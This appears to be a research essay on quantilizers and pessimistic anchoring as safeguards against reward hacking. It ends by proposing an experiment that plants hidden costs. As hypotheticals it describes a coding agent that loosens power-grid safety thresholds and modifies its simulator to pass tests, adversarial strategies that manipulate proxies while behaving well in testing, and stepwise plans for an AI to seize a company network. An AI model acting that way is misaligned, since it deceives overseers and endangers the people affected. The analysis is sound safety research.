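Many offline methods rely on pessimism, and their penalty on an action shrinks as the data on it grow, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This makes sense for estimation error because, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out, an agent can estimate an action's reward accurately if the data contain enough examples of that action. But the agent is estimating the recorded reward, and if that is higher than the true reward, more data will shrink the penalty without bringing the two any closer.

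An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can show the effect. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Reference | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The proxy looks reliable, since its correlation with the true value under the reference is about 0.88. If a pessimistic agent subtracts 1/√n from each answer's proxy reward, where n is the number of times the answer appears in the data, its choice depends on the size of the dataset.

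| Records | Good answer after penalty | Hack after penalty | True value of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.575 | 0.416 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.606 | 0.569 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.615 | 0.618 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.4 |

The pessimistic agent avoids the hack only while the hack is unfamiliar. More data would fix extrapolation error, but it makes this agent worse than an imitator, whose average true value is 0.74. A 0.5-quantilizer gets 0.88 with any amount of data if it has an accurate model of the reference.

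An agent could instead be pessimistic about the reward itself and score each answer by the lowest reward that any plausible reward function assigns it. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) shows that this works for some sets of reward functions but not for others. In one example, the pessimistic agent gives two candidate answers a reward of 0 and so cannot pick out a good one.

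Distance from the reference is also an unreliable guide to risk. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an evaluator's mistakes may lie close to the reference, where a small change in behavior is enough to exploit them. But an evaluator that adds the same bonus to every answer is wrong everywhere and does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. So an agent's good performance on one benchmark at a KL divergence of five nats doesn't show that five nats would be safe under a different reward.

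Only some anchoring methods limit mistakes regardless of cause. A cap on the density ratio limits both kinds of error, so results for best-of-N sampling and quantile filtering carry over best. Results for methods that only penalize unfamiliar actions carry over to hidden harms outside the data, but not to those inside it.

### What small simulated tasks leave out

A disaster that the reference policy causes only rarely can easily go unseen in a benchmark, but a 0.1-quantilizer could make it ten times as common. The harm in most benchmarks is also limited. For example, a hopper that falls gets a low score for one episode, and then the simulator resets.

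The agents may also be too weak to do much harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophe results from competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will fall over whatever its reward, and a random coding agent would hardly be able to get a code change accepted. Their example of a dangerous agent is a very capable coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

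Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much designers would have to tell such an agent to make its reward safe. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Let V be the lowest acceptable value, and let v be roughly the value that the agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary reward. The proxy must then carry at least

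(1/p) · [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true reward. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, this is about 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so designers would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons. The largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000. However, the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one from another. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, which is still very restrictive.

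Their results also offer some support for anchoring. They prove that, however few bits of information the designers can provide, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength does better than the best policy chosen without any information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists, not whether the designers' own proxy would qualify or how they could find the right strength.

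Some failures may appear only when optimization is strong. Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional Goodhart to appear first, then extremal Goodhart, and finally *adversarial Goodhart*, in which some of the options an optimizer considers are strategies that deliberately manipulate the proxy. Such a strategy might behave well throughout testing. Offline benchmarks mostly contain the first two kinds of failure, so an anchor's success on them is weak evidence about how it would handle adversarial Goodhart.

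Another gap is that a more capable agent could build an extraordinary plan from ordinary steps. Someone who manages a company's computers might rent a server, copy a file, create an account or change a password on any working day, but a particular sequence of thirty such steps could give an AI system control of the company's network. An agent that 0.1-quantilizes each step can make that step up to ten times as likely as it is under the reference. Over thirty steps these factors multiply, so the agent could carry out the plan every time even if the reference would do so with probability 10⁻³⁰. The hopper's torques don't combine into anything comparable. In maze benchmarks, agents score well by joining familiar pieces into an unfamiliar route, an ability that could be dangerous under a wrong reward.

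Finally, most of the reference policies in D4RL's tasks for simulated bodies came from training runs, while a capable assistant's reference would probably be a model of human behavior. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model to continue a description of a good and extremely capable person doing a task. The model might produce someone who mistakenly believes they are good, or a brilliant biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. Its rarest outputs might include an AI system pretending to be such a person. Designers would need to estimate the average hidden cost of this reference before choosing q, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone could do this.

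### Objections to quantilizers

Some objections to quantilizers hold however well they do on benchmarks. One is that a q-quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's outputs and found that unsatisfactory.

The equivalence between a quantilizer and an optimizer with n bits runs in both directions. If the reference picks computer programs at random and gives each n-bit program a probability of about q = 2⁻ⁿ, the best n-bit program alone makes up about a fraction q of the reference. Everything in the top fraction q therefore scores at least as well as that program, so the quantilizer does at least as well as an optimizer with n bits. In the other direction, a pseudorandom generator can list samples from the reference. A fraction q of them are in the top fraction q, so the first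 of these should appear after about 1/q samples, and writing down its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer with that many bits, plus a constant number to describe the list, can choose this sample.

This is alarming if the reference is a random program. A dangerous plan that takes 20 bits to describe then has a probability of about one in a million, and a quantilizer with q set to one in a million might choose it every time. The danger is smaller if the reference is human behavior, and quantilizing is useful when success takes far fewer bits than disaster. Suppose people succeed at a task one time in 32, which is 5 bits, and cause a disaster one time in a billion, which is about 30 bits. A quantilizer with q = 1/32 could succeed every time and would cause the disaster at most 32 times in a billion.

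Limiting a message's length isn't enough by itself, because a short message can have large effects. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised a system's pass rate on one measure from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system adopted the evaluator's preferred vocabulary. The system didn't identify defects any more precisely.

A second objection comes from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* if swapping the values of outcomes can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. For every set of values that makes death the best outcome, two rearrangements make a fruit the best. An agent that maximizes value therefore stays alive under two-thirds of the arrangements. If far more outcomes require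 resources or survival than don't, most goals will favor seeking resources or survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this tendency also holds for agents that minimize value, take the best of k random outcomes, or quantilize.

The paper's result for quantilizers assumes that the reference chooses uniformly among the available outcomes, which already requires a powerful agent. As the paper points out, driving to a random destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. If the reference dies 98% of the time and reaches each fruit 1% of the time, a 0.5-quantilizer dies at least 96% of the time, whatever values we assign to the outcomes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a quantilizer with a cautious reference will seek power. It does suggest that people's plans to gain money or influence will score well under many different proxies. A quantilizer may make such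 plans up to 1/q times as common as in the reference.

Turner and Tadepalli also give a reason to distrust reassuring results from weak agents. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it go further. An agent that explores better can leave the room, and most rewards will lead it to do so.

A quantilizer also has no particular reason to remain one, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that it might drop quantilization when it modifies itself or builds another agent. Taylor's bound still limits how much more often it would build an unrestrained optimizer than its reference would. That limit is reassuring if the reference is a group of doctors, but much less so if it is a group of AI researchers, because building optimizers is part of their job.

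The last objection is that developers may not use a safe but weaker agent. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that training a larger model for longer may take less compute than drawing many samples for a few bits of improvement. One reply in the comments is that developers could do the sampling only once and train a second model on the selected samples, although the new model might not respect the cap exactly. Anchoring also works poorly for tasks that people almost never manage, which are some of the most valuable uses of advanced AI. Marklund and colleagues regard reducing the risk without giving up capability as an open problem. These problems could confine quantilizers to tasks that people can already do and where mistakes are very harmful, but they don't make the guarantee false.

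### A stronger experiment

Researchers could test the argument much more directly by planting hidden costs in the data. They would choose a recognizable behavior, make it occur in a known fraction of the reference's episodes, and give those episodes the highest proxy reward. They would then subtract a large penalty from those episodes' true reward, which the agent never sees. Making the penalty larger as the behavior becomes rarer can keep the reference's average hidden cost at 1. The table gives the highest expected hidden cost that each type of agent could incur.

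| Frequency in the reference | Penalty | 0.1-quantilizer | KL limit of 2.3 nats | Maximizer within the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 64 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 430 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 3,200 | 10,000 |

The anchors are indistinguishable when the behavior is common and differ enormously when it is rare, so telling them apart requires many test episodes. A 0.1-quantilizer would show the rarest behavior about once in 1,000 episodes, and measuring that rate to within about 10% would take about 100,000 episodes. This should be feasible in a fast simulator.

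The experimenters should use the same learning algorithm to train agents at many anchor strengths, from pure imitation to no anchor at all. Results at a single strength could be misleading. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a proxy with errors among its highest-scoring answers can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, while performance collapses at a larger one. Demski and Garrabrant likewise warn that loosening a quantilizer may seem to improve it until it suddenly fails.

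During testing, the agents must sample their actions, as Taylor's bound requires, and the experimenters must fix every setting before they see any true rewards. One team could plant the costs while another trains the agents and chooses q from the recorded data and a small sample of human-checked episodes. Unlike designers who rely on human demonstrations, the experimenters could use a simulated reference whose exact probabilities they know. They could then measure how far each agent is from both the reference and the learned model of it.

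Some suitable environments already exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a grid world with tomatoes, a pandemic simulation and a traffic simulation, all with known proxy and true rewards. Its method assumes that the proxy is either right or too optimistic, much as Taylor's bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative. To test the method when this assumption fails, the experimenters changed the grid world's proxy to penalize visits to three of the nine tomato tiles, even though the true reward favors those visits. A test of quantilizers should also include proxies like this one.

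To address capability, the experimenters could attach some of the costs to combinations of common actions, so that no single step looks unusual. They could also repeat the experiment with larger networks, better planning and more computation while keeping q fixed. For an exact 0.1-quantilizer over whole episodes, the expected hidden cost should never exceed 10, however well the agent optimizes. If the measured cost rose past 10 as the agents improved, good scores from weaker agents would be poor evidence that stronger ones are safe.
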